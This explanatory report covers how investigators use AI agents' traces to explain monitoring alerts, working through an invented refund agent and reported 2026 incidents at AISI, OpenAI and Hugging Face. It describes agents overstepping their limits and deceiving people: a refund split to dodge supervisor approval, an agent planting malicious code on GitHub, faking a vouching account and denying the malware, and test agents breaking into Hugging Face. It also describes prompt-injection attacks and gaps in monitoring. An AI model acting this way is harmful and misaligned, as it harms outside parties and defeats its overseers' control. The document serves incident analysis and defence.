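# Using an AI agent's recorded actions to explain an anomalous pattern

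## What an agent's trace records, and what an alert leaves unexplained

An AI agent is an AI model, today usually a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's payment system. Organisations that run agents also tend to run monitors, which are programs that track totals and rates (network traffic, spending, the number of refunds paid) and raise an alert when a figure leaves its normal range. Staff can tell from an alert that something is odd, but not which agent acted, what it did or why. To find out, they turn to the agent's trace, the ordered record of what the agent received, wrote and did.

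### How a run proceeds

*What agentic AI is and does* (OECD) defines AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. An image classifier that only labels pictures has little agency, and a language model that can plan and book a holiday has much more.

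Most agents have the same three parts, which *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists as a language model, software that executes tools, and a control loop that carries text between the two. The loop is necessary because a language model produces only text and cannot itself move money or open a file.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. It begins when someone gives an instruction, which the loop sends to the model with a list of available tools. The model writes some reasoning text (also called its chain of thought) and then a tool call, which contains a tool's name and its arguments, such as an order number and an amount. The loop executes the call, adds the result to everything the model has seen so far, and sends it all back to the model for the next step. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or the loop reaches a time or cost limit.

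No programmer lays down an agent's path in advance. According to *AgentLoupe* (2026), the same request leads to a different and unpredictable set of system actions each time. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) ran three small agent applications (a research assistant, an emergency-response planner and a supply-chain manager) 25 times each and found 22, 25 and 25 distinct traces respectively. These counts don't measure how much the traces differed, and some of the differences may be trivial. Still, an investigator cannot work out what happened in a particular run from the instruction and program code alone.

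### A trace, field by field

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls the record of a run a transcript. In AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a transcript includes the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls, and the tools' outputs.

A hypothetical agent settles refund requests for an online shop, where a supervisor must approve any refund above $200. The agent's run on request 5512 leaves the following trace.

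Run identifier: run-7731. Model version: shop-model-2.3.

| Step and time | Input | Reasoning text | Tool and arguments | Result | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 09:14:02 | Instruction: settle request 5512 under the refund policy | "I need the order first." | read_order (order 88120) | $380 dinner set, arrived broken, complaint nine days old | not needed |
| 2, 09:14:05 | Result of step 1 | "What does the policy allow?" | read_policy (broken goods) | Full refund due; supervisor approves above $200 | not needed |
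| 3, 09:14:09 | Result of step 2 | "The full $380 is due." | issue_refund (order 88120, $380) | Error: no supervisor approval | needed, absent |
| 4, 09:14:13 | Result of step 3 | "The customer has waited long enough. Smaller payments will go through." | issue_refund (order 88120, $190) | Paid | not needed |
| 5, 09:14:15 | Result of step 4 | "Now the other half." | issue_refund (order 88120, $190) | Paid | not needed |
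| 6, 09:14:18 | Result of step 5 | "The request is complete." | close_request (5512, "refunded in full") | Closed | not needed |

The times show the order of the steps and let an investigator match them to times recorded by other systems. The run identifier links the six entries and distinguishes them from those of other runs the same agent was carrying out in the same minute. The model version matters because developers replace models, sometimes without changing the name. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a set of standard field names from an open-source monitoring project, therefore has one field for the model the software requested and another for the model that answered (its examples are "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613"). OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has a field for the agent's version, which is useful because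 a company can rewrite an agent's instructions or swap its tools without changing the model.

The input column lists only what is new at each step, though the model also receives everything from the earlier steps. The approval column records whether a step needed a human's permission and whether anyone gave it.

Each payment in this trace looks fine by itself, since a $190 refund is within the agent's authority and the customer was owed $380. A reader can see the breach of the rule only by reading steps 3, 4 and 5 together. Similarly, Luo and Leon-Garcia note that a database read may be acceptable alone but can indicate a data leak when a message to an outside party follows it. In *Agent System Operations*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) describe an agent whose user wants to keep a medical appointment until a new slot is certain. The agent cancels first and then finds no slot, yet every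 tool call can return a success code. These codes mean that a program ran without a technical fault, but the web's standard success code "is not correctness evidence", according to *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026).

Many real traces record less than this one. The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's conventions advises software makers not to record instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they are bulky and often sensitive. Recording tool arguments and results is also optional. Under those defaults, the trace of run-7731 would contain only tool names, times and one error. An investigator would see one failed refund call and two successful ones, which would look like a payment glitch followed by a retry and perhaps an accidental duplicate. The trace would omit the two $190 amounts, which show that the refund was split.

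The standard fields for a tool call don't include one for approval, so a company that wants one has to add it. Luo and Leon-Garcia's prototype pauses the run at set points, shows the proposed action to a reviewer and logs the decision. In their trials, a script approved everything automatically, and the log recorded this. Without that note, a reader could have mistaken the approvals for human decisions.

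### Three records of the same run

The table lists together material from different sources that different parties control. Investigators need to keep these sources apart because each can be wrong or incomplete in its own way.

The reasoning text is the agent's own account, written by the model. The developer, who built the system, and the deployer, which operates the agent and offers it to users, hold this text. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that other people who report an incident may have no access to it. It is the only one of the three records that gives a reason, such as the customer's long wait in step 4. But that reason is itself text the model generated before acting. Reasoning text is faithful when it reports what actually drove the action, and Ezell and colleagues warn that it is not always faithful.

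The software's log of tool calls comes from the control loop, which the deployer controls. Chan and colleagues observe that a deployer can in principle see all of an agent's inputs and outputs because it runs the system, though it may decide not to store them out of respect for users' privacy. This log does not depend on the model's honesty or accuracy. If the agent had closed request 5512 with the note "refunded in one payment", the log would still contain two payments. But the log can miss what a tool does after the loop calls it. Zheng and colleagues describe a coding agent that picks up a malicious instruction from a web page and plants a back door in the software it was meant to tidy. The log may show only a successful call to "execute script", because the script ran outside the loop.

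Outside systems keep their own logs. For the refund agent, these include the payment processor's ledger, and for a coding agent, the operating system's list of programs started and files opened. Whoever runs the outside system controls its log. This may be a bank, a website or a cloud company, or it may be the deployer, for example when the agent works on the deployer's own machines. The advantage of a log held by another company is that neither the agent nor the deployer wrote it, but it covers only part of what happened. As Chan and colleagues explain, a tool's provider knows only about the traffic that reaches its own service. The payment processor's ledger shows two refunds of $190 to one card. It doesn't show the $200 rule or the refused $380 request, which the shop's own software stopped before it went out.

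Zheng and colleagues built a program, AgentSight, that joins the model's text to the operating system's events. It uses three clues: which program started which, whether an event came within a fraction of a second after the model's response, and whether file names or commands in the response reappear in the event. They then staged an attack in which they told a coding agent to download and build a software project whose notes pointed to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent read the machine's file of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, which ran from the first visit to the page through to the theft. This one staged attack shows that the join can work where the investigator controls the machine, but an investigator who needs a bank's ledger must get the bank to agree to hand it over.

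### How an alert arises

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) separates logs of individual events, traces that link each action to what came before it, and aggregate metrics such as step counts, error rates and delays. The alerts discussed here come from the aggregates. The monitor adds up events over some period and compares the total with the usual total.

Suppose the shop pays an average of 400 refunds a day without a supervisor's approval, with a standard deviation (the typical daily variation) of 20. Its monitor raises an alert when the count is more than three standard deviations above the average, which is 400 + 3 × 20 = 460. On Tuesday the count is 520. The alert includes the measure's name, the count, the threshold and the date.

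The extra 120 payments could have come from sixty runs like run-7731, each turning one supervised refund into two unsupervised ones. They could also have come from 120 customers making small, honest claims after someone dropped a pallet of crockery, or from a single run stuck in a loop that paid the same $15 refund 120 extra times. The total is 520 in each case. When the monitor adds up the payments, it leaves out the run identifiers, the order of the steps and the reasoning text, and nobody can recover them from the sum.

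Totals are still worth monitoring because some problems are visible only in them, and someone reading traces one at a time might find nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues point out that one agent moving data or money quickly may be harmless, while vast numbers doing so at once could overload a server or crash a market. They suggest raising a flag when agents' collective activity passes a threshold.

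Test scores leave the same gap. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that average pass rates show how often agents fail at tasks but not why, so an agent that refused because of its safety training can score the same as one that lacked the skill. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the same problem in security work. In July 2026, AISI's monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor, and staff had to read the agent's activity to find out what it had been doing.

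Even the time on an alert can mislead, because the cause may have come earlier. *Towards an Agent Operating System* gives an example in which an out-of-date memory entry at step 3 causes a failure at step 18. Wang and colleagues print a sample log from a refund system with several agents. The agent that checks the policy writes its answer under the wrong field names, and about a third of a second later a different agent's refund request fails because a field is missing. A monitor that counts errors would attribute the failure to the agent that made the request, so an investigator who starts there has to read back through the log to find the cause.

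### Four questions for an investigator

The investigator first has to find the runs and steps that produced the pattern behind the alert, and then establish four things.

The first question is what the agent did. In run-7731, it made two payments of $190 on an order for which the shop's software had just refused $380. The tool-call log and the processor's ledger can each confirm part of this, and neither depends on the agent's own account.

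The trace contains several possible causes of the split, including the refusal at step 3, the age of the complaint and the wording of the instruction. Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into system factors (training, standing instructions, the surrounding software), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent met) and cognitive errors, such as overlooking or misunderstanding an input. They use "cognitive error" to mean a visible flaw in behaviour, and do not claim that agents think as people do. In the invented case, a factor of each type may have contributed: a model trained to please customers, a payment limit that the shop applied to each payment rather than each order, and a misreading of what the limit was for. The trace shows that the refusal came before the split, but a reader can only infer that the refusal caused it.

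A single trace doesn't show whether the agent would do the same thing again, because runs of the same task diverge. To replay the run, an investigator needs much more than the trace. Ezell and colleagues list the same model version and runtime environment, and settings such as the random seed and the temperature, which governs how much chance enters the model's choice of words. An investigator could restart run-7731 from step 3 twenty times and count how often the agent splits the payment. If it does so in eighteen of those runs, the behavior is much more likely to recur than if it does so in only one.

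The last question is who is responsible. The candidates are the user who gave the instruction, the deployer, the developer and the provider of the tool. Chan and colleagues propose that agents carry identifiers which tie an action to the agent and to the people and companies behind it. With such an identifier and the approval column, an investigator can establish whose agent paid the $380 and that no supervisor approved it. Whether the shop or its software supplier should bear the loss also depends on contracts and law, which are not in the trace. The later sections test how far an investigator can answer each of the four questions from traces.

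## The case for keeping traces and linking them to alerts

An investigator can use a trace only if someone stored it before anyone knew it would matter, and only if the investigator can link the alert to the right runs. Storing traces costs money and exposes users' private information. Some laws require companies to keep logs anyway, but this section considers the reasons to keep them apart from legal obligation.

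### Why live monitoring is not enough

A company can monitor its agents without keeping a record of what they do. Chan and colleagues compare this to a messaging app that deletes abusive messages immediately but doesn't store the chat. Some cloud companies already sell certain customers access to language models while checking for abuse as it happens and storing data only briefly or not at all, which suits businesses with trade secrets.

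A live monitor catches only the problems its makers knew to look for. Chan and colleagues think it works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap or a list of forbidden tools. They also describe an agent with the standing goal of hiring the people who will contribute most to a company over the long term. It screens applications, interviews candidates and makes the final choice. If it is biased against some group, each decision may still look reasonable on its own, and the worst effects may become visible only when someone compares hiring across many companies. By then the agent may no longer be running, so its logs must be kept after it stops.

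Storing traces also preserves short-lived evidence of an attack. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what a report on an attacked agent should contain. They point out that manipulated material may be in the agent's input only before or during the run and then disappear. If an attacker changes a web page at nine and changes it back at ten, the only copy of what the agent read is in the trace. The researchers therefore want companies to store the agent's full input in a form that nobody can alter undetected.

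Chan and colleagues are less definite about how much to keep. They set out a range, from summaries or samples to a complete record for agents in high-risk work, and don't call for immediate adoption of any of it. One way to record less is to log only actions above some level of significance, but whoever sets the level has to guess in advance which actions will matter. If the shop in the invented run-7731 had logged only refund requests above $200, the log would have included the refused $380 request but missed both of the $190 payments that got around the refund limit.

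If an agent handles someone's shopping, banking and email, a complete record of its actions is also a record of that person's life, and Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could use it for surveillance. Their main remedy is to restrict access. Most people who need information would get only statistics, some would get records without names, and an investigator who wanted a named person's records would have to show a compelling need. These limits help, but the records could still leak.

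Stored traces don't help someone investigate an alert unless that person can find the relevant ones. Ezell and colleagues note that a user who reports a problem to OpenAI can include the conversation's identifier, which lets the company's staff find the log. An alert about a weekly total has no such identifier, so someone has to set up the link in advance. The monitor can record which runs contributed to each count, or the company can store every trace with the times, session identifiers and component identifiers that Ezell and colleagues recommend, so that staff can search for the runs later.

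### Which records help to find which causes

Ezell and colleagues took their three groups of causes (system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors) from the study of accidents in aviation and other dangerous industries. Investigators in those industries look for a chain of causes that runs from an organisation's decisions to one person's slip. For agents, the chain ends in a cognitive error, which system and contextual factors make more likely.

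The framework helps people decide what to store by matching causes to information. The table summarizes these matches and adds invented examples involving a refund agent.

| Group of causes | Example with a refund agent | Information that helps to find it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training on customer ratings rewarded the model for saying yes | Standing instructions, system documentation, records of changes, logs of the surrounding software |
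| Contextual factors | Someone altered the returns policy that the agent reads | The user's instruction, documents and web pages the agent read, tool versions, tool errors |
| Cognitive errors (failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out) | The agent took "unopened" to mean "unusable" | Reasoning text, actions and outputs, times and identifiers |

A good reason to keep the reasoning text, actions and times is that they help with all three groups. For cognitive errors, the only other things Ezell and colleagues list are the settings and access an investigator needs to run the agent again. An investigator trying to tell whether an agent misread a policy or understood it and ignored it therefore relies heavily on the reasoning text, which may not faithfully reflect the agent's reasoning.

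Sometimes an agent's output is enough to show what went wrong. Ezell and colleagues imagine a coding assistant that has to add payments to a website. It might overlook existing code and plan a duplicate, misunderstand what a subscription is and leave out the monthly billing, decide to build its own card form when a safer ready-made one was available, or forget to handle errors. Each mistake leaves a different flaw in the finished code, and an investigator could find the flaw without relying on the agent's reasoning.

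Traces reveal least about system factors, because these are the same in every run. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and the new version flattered users. OpenAI suspected that the cause was a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. Someone reading the conversations would have seen the flattery but learned nothing about the training. An investigator needs the developer's record of changes for that, and even with this record, OpenAI could offer only a hypothesis.

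Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a real security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot give away confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the surrounding software had failed to filter the email and the outgoing data, and that an attacker could place text in an inbox the agent read. They could not tell whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or had recognised this and obeyed anyway. A developer would presumably fix these two model faults differently.

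To decide between them, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning text. EchoLeak is therefore decent evidence that public reports contain too little detail to settle a cause. It doesn't show that investigators with full traces would identify the cause correctly, because Ezell and colleagues had no such traces to try the framework on. They describe the framework's purpose as generating hypotheses, which seems the right level of ambition.

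### Telling an attack from a mistake

The attacker's method in EchoLeak was known, but an investigator often starts without knowing whether there was an attack at all. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) argues that, without traces, prompt injection is difficult to distinguish afterwards from what it calls harmful misoperation. OpenClaw is an agent that can browse the web, change files and use other programs on its user's behalf. In prompt injection, an agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page, document or email. Harmful misoperation needs no attacker, because it happens when the user asks for something vague and the agent deletes the wrong files or writes to the wrong person. The damage can be identical in both cases, and the agent does it with the user's own permissions.

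A trace can help explain why an agent did something unusual. Suppose an agent emails a customer list to an outside address. If the trace contains a web page with text telling the agent to send the list to that address, and the address appears nowhere in the user's instruction, prompt injection is by far the better explanation. The trace might instead show that the agent looked up "Martin" in the user's contacts and picked the wrong Martin. The mail server's log would contain the same address in both cases, but not where the agent got it.

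A trace does not always show what caused an action. The trace may contain the planted instruction even though the agent would have sent the list without it, because the user's request was loose enough to allow it. The instruction may also have arrived a week earlier. Li and colleagues note that poisoned notes and history can keep affecting an agent's plans in later turns, so the trace of the harmful run may not contain the original page. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore ask for a record of everything the agent reads from and writes to its memory, which goes beyond what Ezell and colleagues list. Attackers can also distort a log by getting their own text into it, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

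They present all this as a design argument and do not claim to have validated it. They leave for future study whether investigators with good traces can distinguish prompt injection, misoperation and malicious add-ons well enough to respond properly. Their claim is plausible for the customer list but unproven for the harder cases.

The broader principle is auditability, which requires that authorised people can reconstruct and check an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. One company usually can't do this alone. The agent's developer has to build the software that records the trace, including the plans the agent considered and dropped. The deployer has to protect the log and link its own alerts to it. Where several agents pass work to each other, whoever runs the coordinating software has to keep their records linked.

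Li and colleagues add that traces should make it possible to determine which "decision path" the agent followed. A trace can't guarantee this, since its only direct account of the decision is the reasoning text. They also say that auditability doesn't replace prevention. Even a perfect log doesn't restore a deleted folder, and an agent without permission to delete it would have done less harm.

### A worked example: approvals rise from 4% to 7%

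In this invented example, a shop larger than the one in run-7731 uses a refund agent that handles 10,000 requests a week. Normally, 500 of them concern damaged goods, and the agent approves 23% of those (115). The other 9,500 are ordinary requests (wrong size, change of mind), and it approves 3% of those (285). In total, it approves 400 requests in a normal week, or 4%. One week it approves 700, or 7%, and the monitor raises an alert.

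One possible explanation is that a courier has started dropping boxes. Damaged-goods requests grow from 500 to 2,000, ordinary ones fall to 8,000, and the agent treats each type as before. Another is that the mix of requests hasn't changed, but somebody has altered the returns policy that the agent consults. In that case, there are 300 runs in which the agent reads the altered copy and then approves an ordinary request that the real policy would exclude.

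| | Normal week | More breakages | Altered policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged-goods requests | 500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Approved | 115 (23%) | 460 (23%) | 115 (23%) |
| Ordinary requests | 9,500 | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| Approved | 285 (3%) | 240 (3%) | 585 (6.2%) |
| Total approved | 400 (4%) | 700 (7%) | 700 (7%) |

With more breakages, 1,500 requests move from a type with a 3% approval rate to a type with a 23% rate, which adds 1,500 × (0.23 − 0.03) = 300 approvals. With the altered policy, the agent adds the same 300 by approving about twice as many ordinary requests. The alert is the same in both cases, but in the first the agent is doing its job and the shop should ring the courier, while in the second the agent has paid 300 refunds that it shouldn't have.

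If the shop's database contains the type of each request, a clerk can get this far without traces by working out the rate for each type and noticing that the ordinary rate has doubled. This takes a few minutes, and a sensible investigator would start there. But the agent itself may have assigned the types, in which case an agent that had gone wrong could have filed the 300 requests under damaged goods. The clerk also can't tell from the rates why the ordinary rate doubled. A manager may have relaxed the policy, or the developer may have replaced the model. Someone has to read traces to find out what information the agent had when it approved a request.

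Reading all 700 would take a while, so the investigator reads 20. If the shop has linked the alert to the approvals behind it, the investigator can draw the sample from those 700 runs. Under the altered policy, the sample will contain on average 20 × 300/700, or about 8.6, suspect cases. The chance that it contains none, and the investigator misses the altered policy, is less than one in 70,000. If the shop has stored its traces but not linked them to the alert, the investigator has to draw from all 10,000 requests. The average then drops to 20 × 300/10,000 = 0.6, and the chance of finding no suspect case rises to 0.97²⁰, or about 54%.

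The 20 approvals would also look different if the courier were to blame. About 13 of them would concern damaged goods, compared with about three under the altered policy, and none of their traces would contain the altered text. To recognise that text as altered, the investigator has to compare it with the shop's official copy. Eight or nine traces with the same odd clause should prompt that comparison, but a single trace might not.

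Suppose the investigator finds nine approvals in which the agent had read the altered policy. The investigator chose these runs because they ended in approval, so doesn't know how often the agent read the same text and refused. These runs alone therefore can't show that the policy caused the approvals.

If the agent read the altered policy in 315 ordinary runs and approved 300 of them, the approval rate was 95% with that policy and about 3% without it, which would be strong evidence that the altered policy raised approvals. If the agent read it in 4,870 ordinary runs and approved 300, the rate was 6.2% both with the altered policy and without it (285 out of 4,630). The policy would then look harmless, and the investigator should ask about the new model. Another 20 traces, from ordinary requests that the agent refused, would help a lot in telling these cases apart. About ten of them would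 contain the altered text if the policy were harmless, and probably none would if it had led to approval 95% of the time.

Even a 95% approval rate leaves some doubt about whether the altered policy caused the approvals. The agent may open that copy only when a customer's complaint is unusually convincing, in which case the complaint would explain both the reading and the approval. The agent's reasoning text might mention the altered clause, but it might not reflect how the agent reached its decision. The investigator can test the cause directly with a replay, restoring the original policy and running the agent again. The trace also won't show who altered the document, or whether this was an attack or a colleague's careless edit. The document system's own history might, which is one reason Pustozerova and colleagues want a record of where each piece of outside data came from.

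### Precedents in aviation and finance

Regulators in other fields already require records that let investigators work backwards from an event. Large commercial aircraft in the US must carry a cockpit voice recorder and a flight data recorder. In newly built aircraft, the data recorder must monitor at least 88 measurements, according to *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, a page by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. The NTSB treats the recordings as "one of many tools" for finding a probable cause, and Congress forbids it to release the cockpit audio. Finance is the closer parallel, because the problem there was linking records. In the flash crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. *SEC Adopts the Consolidated Audit Trail Rule*, a note by the law firm WilmerHale, connects the crash to a new rule from the SEC, the US markets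 regulator. The adopted rule, *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), says that SEC staff had to "cobble together disparate data". They could not practically follow an order from one market to another, and their records often lacked the customer's identity. The SEC's summary, *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017), says that a central database must be able to link every event to its order from start to finish, and that each order comes with a code for the account holder and for anyone with discretion to trade on the account. Katten, another law firm, puts the system's yearly cost at over $248 million, against an estimate of $55.8 million, and reports that the SEC asks in its April 2026 review whether to abolish it.

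### From debugging to answerability

The market audit trail identifies the people who could have decided on a trade. Many agent traces don't identify anyone comparable, because developers keep them to debug software. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) base an objection on this in *When Agents Act Unwatched*. They understand accountability as a procedure in which whoever acted must answer to a body that can question them, judge them and demand a correction. A log can provide evidence for that procedure but can't replace it. The shop could have a flawless record of its 300 wrong refunds on a developer's server while nobody had the duty to read it or the power to get the money back.

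Shi and DiFranzo looked for signs of such a procedure in 63 public documents about agents, of which 46 were research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Monitoring or traces clearly appeared in 37 of them. Only 6 clearly described a point where a person or rule could stop the agent before it did something consequential, and 4 described a checker independent of the agent. Two clearly included a way to undo or repair the damage, and one clearly included a way for an affected person to challenge the action. That last document was a general work on AI design and not about a running agent.

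One person did most of the classifying behind these numbers, and no second person checked the judgments. A research paper on how agents use tools has little reason to describe a complaints procedure, and companies may have controls that they don't publish. Of the 63 documents, 38 described recovery only in part. The count fairly reflects what people who write about agents pay attention to, but Shi and DiFranzo don't present it as a measure of what companies do.

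Their more worrying argument is that good logs can make matters worse. A company can cite detailed records as proof that it is in control, while in practice it leaves the user to discover an error after the agent has acted, when it may be too late to change anything. This is a reason to do more than keep traces, but the shop still needs them to identify the 300 refunds before it can reverse them.

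What the shop has to add is fairly modest. For one of the 300 refunds in the invented example, it might look like this.

| Question | What a debugging trace contains | What the shop has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the refund? | The agent's name and the run identifier | The account whose permissions the agent used, and the manager who allowed that account to pay refunds |
| Under which rule? | The policy text that the agent read | The version number of the policy in force, and who approved that version |
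| Who can reverse it? | Nothing | The finance team, with a deadline, and a named reviewer for the customer |

An agent can act with an employee's access or through its own account, so the trace should record which it used. Pustozerova and colleagues want the identity behind each tool call recorded so that an investigator can tell whether somebody gave the agent too much access or the agent got around its limits. When one agent passes a task to another, they want the record to lead back to whoever started the task. They also distinguish how independently an agent is supposed to act from how independently it acted during the incident. For example, if a policy requires a human to approve every large refund, an investigator still needs to know whether a human approved the refund in question.

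The entry for the rule would have been useful even before anyone asked who was responsible. If the shop had stored the approved version number next to the text the agent read, it could have found the altered policy on the first day with a simple comparison.

The last row of the table concerns people who may never have dealt with the agent. Shi and DiFranzo emphasise that the person who needs a remedy is often not the one who gave the agent its task. In the invented case, the shop may ask a customer to return a refund they accepted in good faith. That customer has no access to the trace and wouldn't know which run to ask about. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each action an identifier that an affected person can quote, and offering different views of the same record. The developer would see the detailed steps, and the auditor would see the permissions and policy versions. The customer would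 see only their own refund, the reason given for it and whom to contact.

Separate views would also limit the harm from keeping so much. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a company that logs more in response to every gap will collect a great deal about its workers and customers without making it easier for them to get a mistake corrected.

The added entries won't end every dispute, either. The manager allowed the account to pay refunds, somebody else altered the policy, and the developer trained a model that didn't detect the change. Pustozerova and colleagues say that there may be "no single truth of what happened" when people and agents act together. That is a reasonable warning about blame, because a record of who had the authority to approve a refund doesn't establish who was at fault when the agent paid it. But it is too pessimistic about the payments themselves, which the shop can count.

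## Case reports: from an alert to the agent's actions

The examples so far have mostly been hypothetical, but in July 2026 staff at three organisations had to work out from real alerts what AI agents had done. AISI investigated one of its own tests. OpenAI investigated agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face investigated the same break-in without knowing whose agents they were. In both incidents, the agents were taking tests of hacking skill and went after real targets outside the test.

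### Tor traffic at the AI Security Institute

AISI was comparing an old practice network with a new one. Each agent had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data, and AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. Staff had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

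On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through the anonymity network Tor. The alert alone could have meant an outside intruder, an agent fetching a tool by an odd route, or an agent doing something it shouldn't. The team running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes. They found that in one run an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions, which explained the traffic. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

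Staff then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert reading, to find out whether the same thing had happened in others. They catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). They found none in the 44 runs with other models.

The runs were not independent, so these percentages can't be read as simple rates of misbehaviour. According to AISI, one agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and acted on them. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to one long effort by one agent. Treating the 10 runs as ten separate decisions to misbehave would overstate the evidence.

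AISI's technical report describes about 34 hours of that effort. The agent searched GitHub for words from its task and found a project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It submitted code to the project, then wrote to the maintainers under invented names and opened a second account to vouch for the code. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it. It also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

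GitHub's public pages would have shown two accounts agreeing with each other. AISI's traces showed one agent writing for both. In its reasoning text, which AISI summarises, the agent planned to post the second account's comment a few minutes after the first so that it would look independent. GitHub's records alone could not have established the shared authorship or the plan.

The traces also showed that the activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI's general security monitoring detected the Tor traffic after the fact, and nothing was monitoring the test itself as it ran. Because the alert depended on the Tor traffic, an agent that had deceived the same maintainers over an ordinary connection might not have triggered it, although the maintainers, one of whom refused the code, could still have complained.

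AISI partly explained why the agents behaved like this. It had misconfigured the instructions in a number of runs, which led agents to wrongly conclude that they couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. That belief might well have pushed them towards extreme methods. But some agents with correct instructions behaved in the same way, so the error can't be the whole explanation. AISI could make this comparison only because it had reviewed all the runs, not just the one behind the alert.

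AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its targets were real, or to what extent it believed they were characters in a test. The agent's actions would be the same either way. The reasoning text is the most direct evidence, but AISI said its analysis gave a mixed picture. It later replayed the incident to investigate further. AISI also could not say how likely such behaviour is outside a test like this one.

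### What Hugging Face recovered from its side

Unlike AISI, Hugging Face did not hold the traces of the agents it was investigating. It had an intruder in its production systems and did not know who was running it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how the company detected a break-in. Its monitoring uses language models to separate important security signals from everyday noise, and several signals together pointed to an intrusion. Staff then used AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, work out the order of events, identify the passwords and access keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

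Hugging Face first tried commercial AI services, but the log was full of attack commands. The services blocked it because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines.

A fuller timeline followed on 27 July. It covers roughly 17,600 actions in 6,280 clusters over five days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

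| Date | Actions recovered |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

Hugging Face's own server logs cannot have recorded all of these actions. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the agents first succeeded in extracting data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. By then they had already taken thousands of the actions in the table. Hugging Face traced earlier actions by combining its own logs with logs the agents had left behind. The agents had also passed some of their commands and results through public files on Hugging Face's site, which probably helped.

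Reconstructing the attacker's actions did not reveal who the attacker was. On 16 July, the company wrote that it didn't know which model had powered the agents, and suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or a downloadable model without restrictions. Both suggestions were wrong. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was running them in a test with some safeguards off, and most used an unreleased research model.

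Hugging Face's records also couldn't show how the agents got out of OpenAI's test environment. On 28 July, a day after the detailed timeline appeared, Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, was still waiting for OpenAI to explain this.

### How two investigations became one

OpenAI's agents were active inside Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and nobody at OpenAI noticed at the time. The alert that started OpenAI's investigation came six days later and was about an attack by agents on OpenAI's own research systems.

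| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Locks the remaining agents out | Does not know of the break-in |
| 16 July | Announces the break-in, attacker unknown | |
| 17 July | | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | | Receives an alert about unusual activity in its research systems; sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the access keys OpenAI asks about | Finds Hugging Face access keys among the agents' files, asks Hugging Face to cancel them, and recognises the link |
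| 21 July | | Announces publicly that its models were involved |

In the 17 July conversation, two companies that each had half of the evidence discussed the incident without recognising the connection. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, lists this contact under 16 July. OpenAI's later written report separates Hugging Face's announcement on the 16th from OpenAI's enquiry the next day, so 17 July is more likely. Both accounts agree that the companies made the connection on 20 July.

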